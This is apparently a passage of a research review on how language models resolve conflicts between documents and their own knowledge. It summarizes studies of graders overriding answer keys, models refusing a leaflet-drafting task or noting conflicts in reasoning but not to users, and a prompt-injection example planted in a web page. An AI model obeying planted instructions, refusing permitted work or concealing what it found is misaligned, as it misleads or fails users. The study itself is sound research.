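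Two models might each know the answers to half of a set of questions. If the first guesses wrongly on half of the other questions and declines the rest, 67 percent of its answers will be right. If the second guesses wrongly on only one in ten of them and declines the rest, 91 percent of its answers will be right. The second model has much better reason to trust its memory when a document contradicts it.

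The reliability rule requires a model's internal confidence, which shows in how consistently it gives the same answer, to match the facts. Users also need the confidence a model expresses, such as "I'm fairly sure", to match its internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this second match faithful uncertainty. A model can have it and still be badly calibrated if its internal confidence is high for claims that are false.

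### Whether models can judge a source

The rule also requires estimating d, and models seem to be worse at that. When Huang and colleagues used a confidence threshold to choose between answers, GPT-4o scored 74.3 percent if the threshold applied to its own answer and 62.1 percent if it applied to the document's. The gap was similar for GPT-4o mini and somewhat smaller for Llama 3 8B.

Models have sensible general preferences among sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables, each attributed to an invented source. The tables described invented people, places and organizations, so the models couldn't answer from memory. On average across the models, they preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts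 with more followers.

Repetition overturned this order. Every model preferred a social media account's table to the government's when the account's table appeared twice. When two different accounts supported one claim but the table appeared only once, with both names above it, the models still favored the government. They responded to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Treating copies as independent evidence in this way makes copying a false story an effective way to spread it. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed almost four-fifths of the effect.

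A model may know which source is better and still not act on that knowledge. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labeled each with a web address. They told models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to decline to answer if they had no better source. These are the error rates, in percent, when the unreliable source was fan fiction.

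| | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction against Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 91.2 | 33.0 |
| **GPT-4o** | 99.8 | 24.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 71.3 | 6.7 |
| **o4-mini** | 96.7 | 2.3 |
| **o3** | 99.8 | 2.8 |

The last three models, which reason at length before answering, nearly always chose Britannica over fan fiction. When no better source was available, o3 repeated the fan fiction's claim almost every time. The models could rank two sources but rarely rejected a single source as too weak to use, even though the rule requires them to do so when both m and d are low.

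Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't always use its own judgments about sources when it answered. When asked for a factual summary of an agency, it noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should look for confirmation elsewhere. It found none, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story. In a test with real news articles, each containing an added detail, Gemini declined to say what color shirt Colin Powell had worn because two articles disagreed. When asked, it said the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but it had not used that to choose between them.

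Models may also mistake a clear style for reliability. Augenstein found that models made heavy use of pages from fact-checking sites, probably because such pages are assertive and direct. References to outside sources, which a careful reader would value, had little effect. A hoaxer can easily write in an assertive style and also imitate a trusted publication, as the makers of the fake *Le Point* video did.

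Better estimates would fix many of these errors, but even with perfect estimates, the rule would find the answer most likely to be true, which isn't always what the user wants. A pupil working through "Suppose Paris is not the capital of France" needs the model to follow that premise even though its reliability is zero.

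## The case for letting the task and the user decide

The pupil with the Paris exercise knows that Paris is the capital of France, so a model that corrected the premise would be answering a question the pupil hadn't asked. According to the fourth view, which starts from cases like this, no single rule about documents and memory can suit every request, because people want different things from the same text.

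### Two questions about one document

Kintsch's distinction also applies to what a user asks. A researcher collecting examples of medical misinformation might ask what maximum dose is given on the web page with the planted drug dose. That question is about the text, so the page's figure is the right answer even though it is ten times too high. A patient who asks how much of the drug they can safely take is asking about the world, and the page is only one piece of evidence for that.

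Translating, summarizing and extracting data are about the text, while fact-checking and giving advice are about the world. A literature review involves both, since the writer has to report each new paper accurately and compare it with what the field already knew. The Paris exercise is different because the pupil wants to know what would follow if something were true.

The view also holds that a model should tell the user about a conflict when it could change what the user does. The patient needs a warning about the dose. Someone translating a satirical article doesn't need a note on every false sentence, and the pupil doesn't need one at all. A lawyer with a misleading brief might want a separate list of doubtful claims after the summary.

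A useful warning gives the source of each answer, as in "Your document names Matt Garman; my training data name Andy Jassy, but they may be out of date." If the warning is only a general remark that the document may contain errors, the reader doesn't know what to check.

### The same conflict in five tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested the idea in *Task Matters* by keeping the conflict the same and changing the task. They began with questions that have at least two defensible answers. To find out which one each model believed, they asked about every answer several times in different words, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other.

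Each question came with three passages. One supported the model's answer, one supported a different but plausible answer, and one supported an absurd answer. For example, a model might believe that a boulder from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible passage attributed the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the absurd one to a dance party.

The models then did five tasks, which need different amounts of outside knowledge:

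- **Copying.** The model copies the sentence that answers the question. It needs no knowledge of the subject.
- **Passage only.** The model answers from the passage alone, which takes some interpretation but no remembered facts.
- **Memory only.** The model ignores the passage and answers from what it believes.
- **Passage and memory.** The model combines the two and gives both answers if they differ.
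- **Two passages.** The model reads one passage that agrees with its memory and one that doesn't, as it might after a web search, and reports both answers.

One question was about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. Suppose a model believes the answer is fishing, but the passage describes residents working in IT, medicine and engineering. The right answer is those professions on the passage-only task, fishing on the memory-only task, and both on the last two tasks.

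The scores are out of 100 and come from one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The passage-only and memory-only rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the scores in the other rows include partial credit.

| | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Absurd contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| **Passage only** | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| **Memory only** | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
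| **Passage and memory** | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| **Two passages** | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference to copying. But it lowered accuracy by more than 30 points when the model had to answer from the passage alone, even though the passage contained the answer, and by about as much when the model had to ignore the passage. So the same model, facing the same conflicts, relied too much on memory in one task and too much on the passage in another. A test that used just one of these two tasks would have missed one of the problems.

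The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, had similar trouble. On the memory-only task, it scored 89.2 percent when the passage matched its memory, 33.7 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8 percent when the contradiction was absurd. On the passage-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its memory.

The memory-only result is less serious than it looks. GPT-5.2 failed to follow an instruction to ignore the passage, but the answer it switched to was often defensible, so switching didn't necessarily introduce an error. People also find it hard to ignore what they have just read, as the experiments with errors in stories showed.

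The passage-only result also looks less reliable for Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models. When Sun and colleagues varied how forcefully they worded the instructions, the model did better on passages that contradicted its beliefs than on passages that agreed with them, the opposite of its result in the main test. With neutral wording, it scored 57.5 percent on plausible contradictions and 44.8 percent on passages that agreed with its beliefs.

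Adding an explanation to the passage helped or hurt depending on the task. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the plausible passages to explain why their answers were right, Qwen2.5-14B's passage-only score rose from 70.2 to 85.5 percent and its memory-only score fell from 25.7 to 4.1 percent. Repeating the original passage until it was equally long also improved passage-only scores, and it pulled models away from their memory less than the explanations did. Any method that makes a model follow documents more closely, including the decoding and training methods described earlier, will help with some requests and harm others unless it is switched on and off to suit the request.

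The most discouraging results for this view come from the tasks that required two answers. Partial credit hides how rarely models gave both, because naming only one right answer still earns about 67 points, close to what most models scored. On the passage-and-memory task with a plausible contradiction, none of the five open models gave exactly the two expected answers more than about 2 percent of the time, although the prompt warned them that the source might be unreliable and told them to list every correct choice. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 on two passages with a plausible contradiction, also no better than always naming one right answer.

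### Grading against a wrong answer key

In grading, only the text should count. Developers often use one model to mark another's answers because it's faster and cheaper than paying people. The grader is given a question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked, and has to decide whether the two answers match. Its own belief about whether the reference is correct shouldn't affect the mark.

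Sun and colleagues found a case where it did matter. A passage claimed that people could treat most toothaches at home, with remedies such as sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether you can treat a toothache without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being graded also said yes and repeated the passage's remedies. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. It should not have failed an answer that matched the reference on those grounds, though the danger would have been a good reason to warn a patient.

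Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions from four public datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as one person's name in place of another's. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. For each question, they also had a model write two full-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement.

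Each grader then marked both answers against both references. It should have accepted answers that matched the reference it was given and rejected the rest. In one example, the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer were "Bing Russell". The grader reasoned that the reference was wrong and the real enemy was Shere Khan, so it marked the answer incorrect.

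The researchers tested 13 models. The drop was largest on a set of science questions with random replacements. Here are the percentages of correct marks for five of the models on that set.

| | Original references | Replaced references |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| **Qwen3-30B, reasoning version** | 99.0 | 85.2 |
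| **GPT-5** | 97.6 | 95.3 |

With the replaced references, GPT-4o did no better than a grader that rejected every answer, which would score 50 percent. It accepted only 14 percent of the answers that matched those references. Llama 3.3 did even worse because it not only rejected answers that matched the reference but also accepted more than half of the true answers that didn't, in effect grading mostly by its own beliefs.

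The graders could clearly compare two answers. When the replacement was a wrong answer that the grader itself believed, the difference between original and replaced references almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. The second view recommends holding firmly to settled facts, which is sensible when somebody wants the truth but causes errors when a model is grading.

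Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference reduced the drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step before judging increased the drop to 66.2 points, though the same instruction helped when the replacements were plausible. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases with random replacements in which reasoning had turned a correct mark into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

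The problem had largely disappeared in GPT-5, which never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of replacement. This doesn't fit well with Sun and colleagues' suggestion that the bias may grow in stronger models, which they based partly on GPT-5.2's difficulty ignoring passages. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a grader, and checking whether two short answers match is probably easier than setting aside a persuasive passage.

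Older graders can still distort published results. If a model follows the altered passage about the First World War and answers "Taiwan", a grader like GPT-4o may mark the answer wrong even though it is correct under the test's rules. The tested model would then look less faithful than it is.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully behave this way.

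Much of the Spec concerns authority, or whose instructions a model should follow. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update ranked the Spec's fixed rules first, followed by system-level instructions, the developer, the user and finally default guidelines. The 2025 versions gave quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority unless someone higher up granted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the latest version, dated October 29, 2026.

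On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added a qualification that in some cases a model may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get a program running, and the agent opens the setup instructions that came with it. The user presumably wants the agent to follow those steps, but would not want it to follow one that deleted their other projects.

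On August 18, 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec's guidance on "false or unsupported premises", meaning claims that a question takes for granted. Two earlier cases show how hard this guidance is to apply. The question "When did Trump die of rabies?" has a false premise, while WIRED's question about why the United States had captured Maduro had a true one. Training data alone could offer equally little support for both premises, so a model would need to search before correcting either user.

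The October 2026 version reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. A new section, "Consider context carefully", deals with past conversations, files, tool results and memories, which are notes saved from earlier chats and given to the model as context, separate from what it learned in training.

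*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article for IT professionals, gives the fullest account of the Model Spec section. Under it, a model shouldn't use a piece of context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood by the model or unsuitable for the audience. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and answer fully and accurately if the user asks how it used the context.

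If something is unclear or sensitive, or acting on it would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. The Spec's example is an agent that normally pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when the bank details on an invoice have changed. This is close to a knowledge conflict, except that the old and new details are both in the context. The change could be a genuine update or a fraud, and the agent can't tell which from the invoice alone.

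According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the section explains how context should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. It therefore helps a model work out which question the user is asking, but is less useful for deciding which of two factual answers is true.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

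The constitution is more direct about documents, search results and tool outputs, which Claude should judge by how reliable they are likely to be. Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of low-quality websites. This is close to the third view, since the amount of trust depends on the source.

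The constitution also mentions that Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines, such as how to weigh search results of differing reliability. The constitution doesn't include that guidance, so a reader can't tell how Claude should choose between, say, a newspaper report and a fact it learned firmly in training.

### Believing a document and obeying it

Both companies distinguish between believing what a document says and following instructions in it. A web page might state that a museum opens at ten and also contain the sentence "Send the user's contact list to this address." A model can reasonably believe the opening time while ignoring the instruction. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should take into account that the instructions are there but shouldn't follow them just because the email contains them.

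A model should believe a source if the source is accurate, but should follow its instructions only if the source's role in the conversation gives it that authority. An encyclopedia that is right about almost everything still has no authority to instruct the model, whereas a user does, even if half of what they believe about history is wrong.

If believing a page also meant obeying it, anyone whose page a model trusted could take control of the model, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Sun and colleagues warn that models that follow their context more closely could be easier to attack this way. But if models ignored everything in a page because the page has no authority, search would be useless.

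The distinction matters even when nobody is attacking the model. The staff handbook's rule about taking lunch before 11 a.m. is an instruction to employees. The model should treat it as a fact about the employer and report it when an employee asks about lunch. The model doesn't have to obey the rule, but it has no reason to doubt that the rule exists.

But the separation only protects against commands, and a model that never obeys its documents can still do serious harm by believing them. The planted page about drug doses contains no instructions, yet it can lead a patient to take ten times too much. Changed bank details on an invoice aren't a command either, but a payment agent that believes them will send the money to a thief.

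### The guidelines and the four documents

The handbook is the easiest of the four documents for both companies. The employee wants to know the employer's rule, so following their intent means reporting it. Anthropic's test of reliability also supports reporting it, because the employer makes the rule.

Anthropic's advice to judge the source would lead Claude to accept an established news site's true report that Spain won the 2026 final. OpenAI's emphasis on honesty also favors accepting it. But "Consider context carefully", as Cornelißen describes it, covers the risk of outdated information in the context, while here the outdated information is in the model's weights. The constitution's passage on documents doesn't address outdated weights either, so neither provides guidance on how much less a model should trust its memory as its training data get older.

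One of the Spec's new rules requires OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule covers actions, so it wouldn't directly stop a model from dismissing a news report as fiction. A similar rule for documents might have helped Gemini 3 handle real news from 2026.

The planted page is a harder case. Anthropic asks for skepticism toward low-quality websites, which would cover an obvious hoax site but not a professional-looking page or a copy of a trusted one. OpenAI's guidance on false premises is relevant if the user repeats the false dose in the question, and the invoice example suggests checking before a high-stakes action. None of the principles Cornelißen lists covers a web page that contradicts what the model learned in training, or specifies how much evidence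 is enough to override a well-founded belief.

Both companies allow a model to answer the school exercise on its own terms. OpenAI's value of faithfulness to human intent favors following the premise, since the pupil has made the intent obvious. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere claims, and a model isn't lying when it answers within a framework that is clear from the context, as the word "suppose" makes it here.

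Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Of the four documents, the handbook and the exercise also have obvious answers. The guidelines are least specific about the news report and the planted page, where a model most needs help telling an update from a falsehood.

### When users don't say which question they mean

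The main difficulty with this view is that people often don't say whether they are asking about the text or the world. Someone might upload a medicine leaflet and ask, "What's the maximum dose?" If the model repeats the leaflet's figure, a misprint could harm a patient, but if it silently corrects the figure, a proofreader checking the leaflet would miss the mistake.

Defenders can reply first that the ambiguity matters only when the two answers differ. If the leaflet gives the correct dose, both questions have the same answer, and the model doesn't need to know which one the user meant. Augenstein's finding that conflicts are rare in real retrieval suggests that the two answers match for most requests.

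The remaining cases often contain clues. "Summarize" and "according to" suggest that the user wants to know what the text says, while "should I" suggests that they want to know what is actually true. The product can also make this clear. Questions put to a contract-review tool are almost always about the contract, and the developer can say so in the instructions.

When the context doesn't show what the user wants, a model can usually answer both questions in two sentences: "The leaflet gives a maximum of 40 mg. The usual maximum is 4 mg, so check this before taking any." This serves both the proofreader and the patient. As Mowshowitz describes it, the current Spec similarly recommends that a model cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where it can and ask for clarification where it needs to. Asking is worth the interruption before a payment or a dose, but a chatbot that asked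 about every uploaded file would be tiresome to use.

Giving both answers has a drawback when the model's memory is unreliable. In the earlier example, where memory was right 70 percent of the time and documents 90 percent, a model that warned about every disagreement would cast doubt on a correct document in almost three-quarters of its warnings, and users would soon learn to ignore them. The model should warn users only when it has good reason to be confident or when a mistake would be serious.

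Working out which question the user is asking is enough to decide how to use the brief, the handbook and the exercise. But if the user wants to know what is true, the model still has to decide whether to believe the document, and for that it needs the same estimates of reliability that the third view requires.

Some tasks also leave no room for a warning. A program that pulls doses from thousands of leaflets into a database may accept only one number for each drug, and nobody will read an explanation. The developer has to decide in advance whether the database should record the printed doses or the correct ones, and could add a second field where the model can flag possible errors.

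## Whether current models defer too much or too little

The four views give different advice partly because they assume that models fail in different ways. Training models to follow documents more closely helps if they mostly reject true documents, but does harm if they mostly repeat false ones. Experiments have found models deferring too much far more often than too little, but most used only false documents, which can't show whether a model rejects true ones.

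### Passages on one side or both

In 2023, Xie and colleagues measured how often fluent passages written to contradict a model's beliefs changed its answers. One passage stated that the capital of the Kingdom of France was Néma, a town in Mauritania, and cited the French government's website. When given only two such passages, ChatGPT chose their answer over its own 96 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 91 percent of the time.

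Both models kept their beliefs far more often when some of the passages supported those beliefs. The table gives the percentages, leaving out replies of "uncertain".

| Passages for and against the model's answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **None for, two against** | 4 | 9 |
| **One for, two against** | 30 | 50 |
| **One for, one against** | 43 | 65 |
| **Two for, two against** | 63 | 75 |
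| **Two for, one against** | 86 | 91 |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but under the third view, a model should keep its belief when the passages are evenly split, because its memory is further evidence. The effect of order is harder to defend. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its belief 33 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when it came second.

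### Calling up the model's own answer

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, from May 2026, Jeripity Venkata argues that studies seemed to disagree about how stubborn models are because they had tested different situations, which the paper calls regimes:

- **Document alone.** The model sees one document, and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer. The quality of the document matters most.
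- **Document against a stated answer.** The model's own answer is also in the conversation. The strength of its memory matters most.
- **Task decides.** The instructions tell the model which source to use.

The 450-question test described earlier, which paired each question with one false sentence, compared the first two situations. The table shows what percentage of the time each model gave the false answer for the least-known and best-known thirds of the subjects. In the last two columns, the model had already answered the question from memory in the same conversation.

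| | Alone, least known | Alone, best known | After own answer, least known | After own answer, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 |

All the models except Gemini resisted the false sentence clearly more often once they had given their own answers. Reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence had little effect, and the model still gave up 98 percent of its correct answers, which is over-deference.

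The cause of the extra resistance isn't certain. When models had answered first, the next message began "New source disagrees", which also warned them of a conflict. The warning could account for some of the increase.

The instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five gave the false answer every time. When the instructions said that the document might contain errors and that the model should use its own knowledge, the rate fell to 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for Claude and 12 percent for Gemini, but only to 51 percent for Llama and 71 percent for DeepSeek.

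So the first three models still had their knowledge and could use it. A bare statement followed by a question about it looks like a reading exercise, and on the fourth view, a model that treats it as one does nothing wrong. The rates near 100 percent may reflect how models interpret such a prompt more than what they would accept as true.

A passage can also suppress an answer the model would otherwise give, even without contradicting it. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Sitao Cheng and others in which six models failed to use their stored knowledge in more than 60 percent of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. In tests by Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the answer it had firmly held only 10 percent of the time after one irrelevant passage, and chose "uncertain" 72 percent of the time. That caution is defensible if ChatGPT interpreted the prompt as requiring an answer from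 the passage. Llama 2 7B, however, gave an irrelevant answer 92 percent of the time. Without irrelevant passages for comparison, researchers could mistake some of this suppression for trust in the document.

### What predicts the winner in open models

*Memory vs. Context?*, from September 2026, looked for factors that predict whether a model will follow a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models generally relied more on memory. Replacing the statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or word fragments) made all 31 models more likely to follow it, typically by 19 percentage points. This directly tests Jeripity Venkata's claim that the quality of a lone document matters, which rested mainly on earlier studies.

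Other factors had no consistent effect. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the rate at which one Pythia model gave the false answer from 29 to 93 percent, but made other models up to 39 points less likely to give it. Training a raw model to be an assistant reduced reliance on memory by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 21 points in Ministral 3's instruction-following models.

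The wording of the prompt mattered even more. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with words like "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

In the smallest models, following the context may not involve anything like trust. Changing the statement to "The capital of Poland is *not* London" left the smallest Pythia model about as likely to favor London, probably because it was just repeating a nearby city name. The same change made the biggest Pythia model 42 points less likely to favor the named city.

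### Arguments about disputed issues

When a question has no agreed answer, we can't say that a model defers too much or too little, but researchers can still measure how far a text moves it. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 American debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, with hundreds of arguments written by people. They asked models to choose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side.

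Models often started with firm positions. In 39 percent of model-issue pairs, at least 95 percent of replies took the same side before the model read any arguments. Arguments could still move models a long way. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues, but it supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favor and opposed it 97 percent of the time after reading only arguments against.

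Adding a single argument to the prompt sometimes changed the view a model expressed. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it took a negative view of the law every time. Adding one favorable argument cut that to 7 percent of the time. With no arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83 percent of the time. It stopped declining when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones.

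Each of the five models tested on all 107 issues had some issues on which one-sided arguments changed nothing. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more favorable to a TikTok ban after reading arguments against it. The overall "open-mindedness" scores were only about 5 to 7 out of 100, but they understate how far the models could shift because they count only shifts that reverse a model's usual position. They also give the most weight to reversals caused by balanced arguments, which arguably shouldn't change a model's mind.

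Triedman and Shmatikov also summarize results from ConflictBank, a 2024 collection of 533,000 claims paired with evidence. The models tested on it were highly receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that matched their beliefs, much as Xie and colleagues found. Plausible claims close to a model's existing knowledge caused more confusion than blatant errors did.

Within a model family, larger models were more susceptible to conflicting documents than smaller ones. This seems to contradict Fouilhé and colleagues, who found that larger models relied more on memory. One possible explanation is that larger models are better both at remembering facts and at following an argument, so they rely on memory when given a bare false statement but defer to a page of evidence.

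### When the user wants the truth

Web search is a better test of over-deference than giving a model a sentence and a question, because someone who asks an AI agent to look something up usually wants to know what is true. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 questions and rewrote the search results to contain false answers.

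When given plausible false answers, the models gave up a correct answer 56 percent of the time on average, ranging from 21 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. On a smaller set of questions, four leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, gave up between 33 and 40 percent of their correct answers. Those rates are still high, though far below the 98 percent for GPT-5.5 in Jeripity Venkata's test.

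Some of the errors concerned settled facts. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. The test was hard, though, because each question had one fixed false answer, which an agent would presumably have found again if it had repeated the search. Sources on the real web would rarely agree on a mistake about Laika.

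The models also often accepted errors they could have caught themselves. In another test, Yang and colleagues altered the output of a program the models used for arithmetic. OpenAI's models could solve 85 to 94 percent of the problems without the program, but they accepted the altered result on about half or more of the problems they could solve.

Luo and colleagues tested five leading models in November 2026, using only facts that all five reliably got right. In multiple-choice tests, the models usually chose the false answer given in the document, except on a set of documents with blatantly absurd claims. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, mentioned conflicts considerably more often in their reasoning than in their responses to the user.

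In more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a user would also be least likely to catch. Among the leading models, GPT-5.4 tended to finish the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused.

### Counting both errors

A test needs both true and false claims to show whether models defer too much or too little. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions with a claim that was right or wrong. Models that had the right answer kept it against a wrong claim only 31 to 41 percent of the time on average, depending on the question set and whether the claim came from a user or a document. When a model had the wrong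 answer, it accepted a correct claim 78 to 90 percent of the time.

The models deferred too much in 59 to 69 percent of the cases where they could, and too little in 10 to 22 percent. The study tested no model newer than GPT-4o and the Qwen3 family, and most of the models had to answer without reasoning first.

A model that over-defers at a higher rate than it under-defers doesn't necessarily make more errors by over-deferring, because documents are usually right. In the earlier example, the document alone was right on 27 of 100 questions and memory alone on 7. A model that over-deferred on 65 percent of the 7 and under-deferred on 15 percent of the 27 would make between four and five errors of each kind. If documents were more reliable, under-deference would cause more errors than over-deference.

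Reducing one error can also increase the other. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of right and wrong claims. Afterward, it kept a correct answer when shown a wrong claim 67 percent of the time, up from 18 percent, but accepted only 65 percent of true corrections, down from 92 percent. In the example above, these changes would cut over-deference errors from about six to two per 100 questions and raise under-deference errors from about two to nine.

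The clearest evidence that models defer too little comes from tasks that require answering only from a passage. Sun and colleagues found that even on these tasks, a model was less accurate when the passage conflicted with its memory. But its memory was often right in these tests, so the model was failing to follow instructions more than rejecting accurate information.

### Why such deferential models deny the news

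These results seem hard to reconcile with chatbots that denied Maduro's capture or dismissed headlines from 2025. ChatGPT's denial is easier to explain, because the chatbot had no document to defer to and answered correctly once it searched, as CJR reported. Models differ greatly in how they respond without a document. When *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested them on events after their knowledge seemed to end, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99 percent of the time and Gemma 3 4B only 13 percent.

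Gemini 3 was shown real headlines and still called them fake, possibly because believing them would have required revising so much of what it knew. Accepting a false claim about a film's director requires a model to change only one belief. A news story from after the model's training cutoff may have an unfamiliar date and mention officeholders, products and events the model has never encountered. To believe the story, the model has to accept that much of its knowledge is out of date.

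The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who sorted their questions by how quickly the answers change. Models adopted false answers more often for fast-changing facts than for fixed ones, so they don't seem to resist updates in general. But each false answer changed only one fact, and none of these studies varied how much of a model's knowledge a document would overturn, so this explanation is untested.

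Reasoning before answering is another possible cause. Yang and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 that reason at length with versions that don't. When given altered search results, the larger model gave up 66 percent of its correct answers without reasoning and 44 percent with it. For the smaller model, reasoning cut the share from 75 to 39 percent. Researchers haven't tested whether reasoning also makes models reject more true reports, as it should if it makes them more suspicious of everything. Gemini 3's doubts about real search results did appear in its reasoning, but a few incidents can't show how common this is.

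The source might matter too, since Gemini dismissed headlines a user pasted in but accepted them when its own search found them. Experiments have found only small effects. In Li and colleagues' study, documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 comparisons, but the difference nearly disappeared when the claims were more detailed and fitted the question. Yang and colleagues found that false information was about as persuasive from a web search as from the user, although the source mattered much more for the results of calculations.

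Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 which color code belonged to an invented item. The model adopted a false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code came in a tool's output and in all 60 when it came in ordinary text. Because the codes were invented, the model had no memory of its own that could conflict with them.

The source alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Gemini changed its answer. Its search tool may also have given it more evidence, such as several reports that agreed on the date. But none of these comparisons between sources used true reports of recent events, and a model might treat a user's surprising news differently.

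### What the tests leave out

Most of the documents in these studies are false and were generated by a language model or from a template. Some are also implausible. One of Jeripity Venkata's sentences named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. A model can reject that claim from the dates alone, so rejecting it shows little about how the model would handle a well-made forgery.

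The texts are usually short, often a single sentence or paragraph, while a real search may return several long pages that partly disagree. Many of the questions are about films, books and capital cities. These questions are easy to score, but wrong answers to them seldom cause harm, and most of the correct answers don't change.

The studies that look most closely at what causes deference also use smaller models. Fouilhé and colleagues needed each model's probabilities, so they could test only open models, and they gave even the reasoning models only ten tokens to answer. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Jeripity Venkata used a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In a chatbot, those instructions often include the current date, which could affect whether the model believes a recent news report.

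### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would start with facts that a model consistently states without a document. Half of these facts, such as who runs a company, would have changed since the model's cutoff, and researchers would give the model a true report of the change. The other half would still be correct, and researchers would give the model an invented report of a change, written in the same style.

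The model couldn't tell from memory which reports were true, so the reports would need the same clues to their reliability that real ones have. For example, a true report might appear on several established news sites and an invented one on a single unknown site. Repeating the test without those clues would show how much the model relied on them.

The researchers would then vary three things separately:

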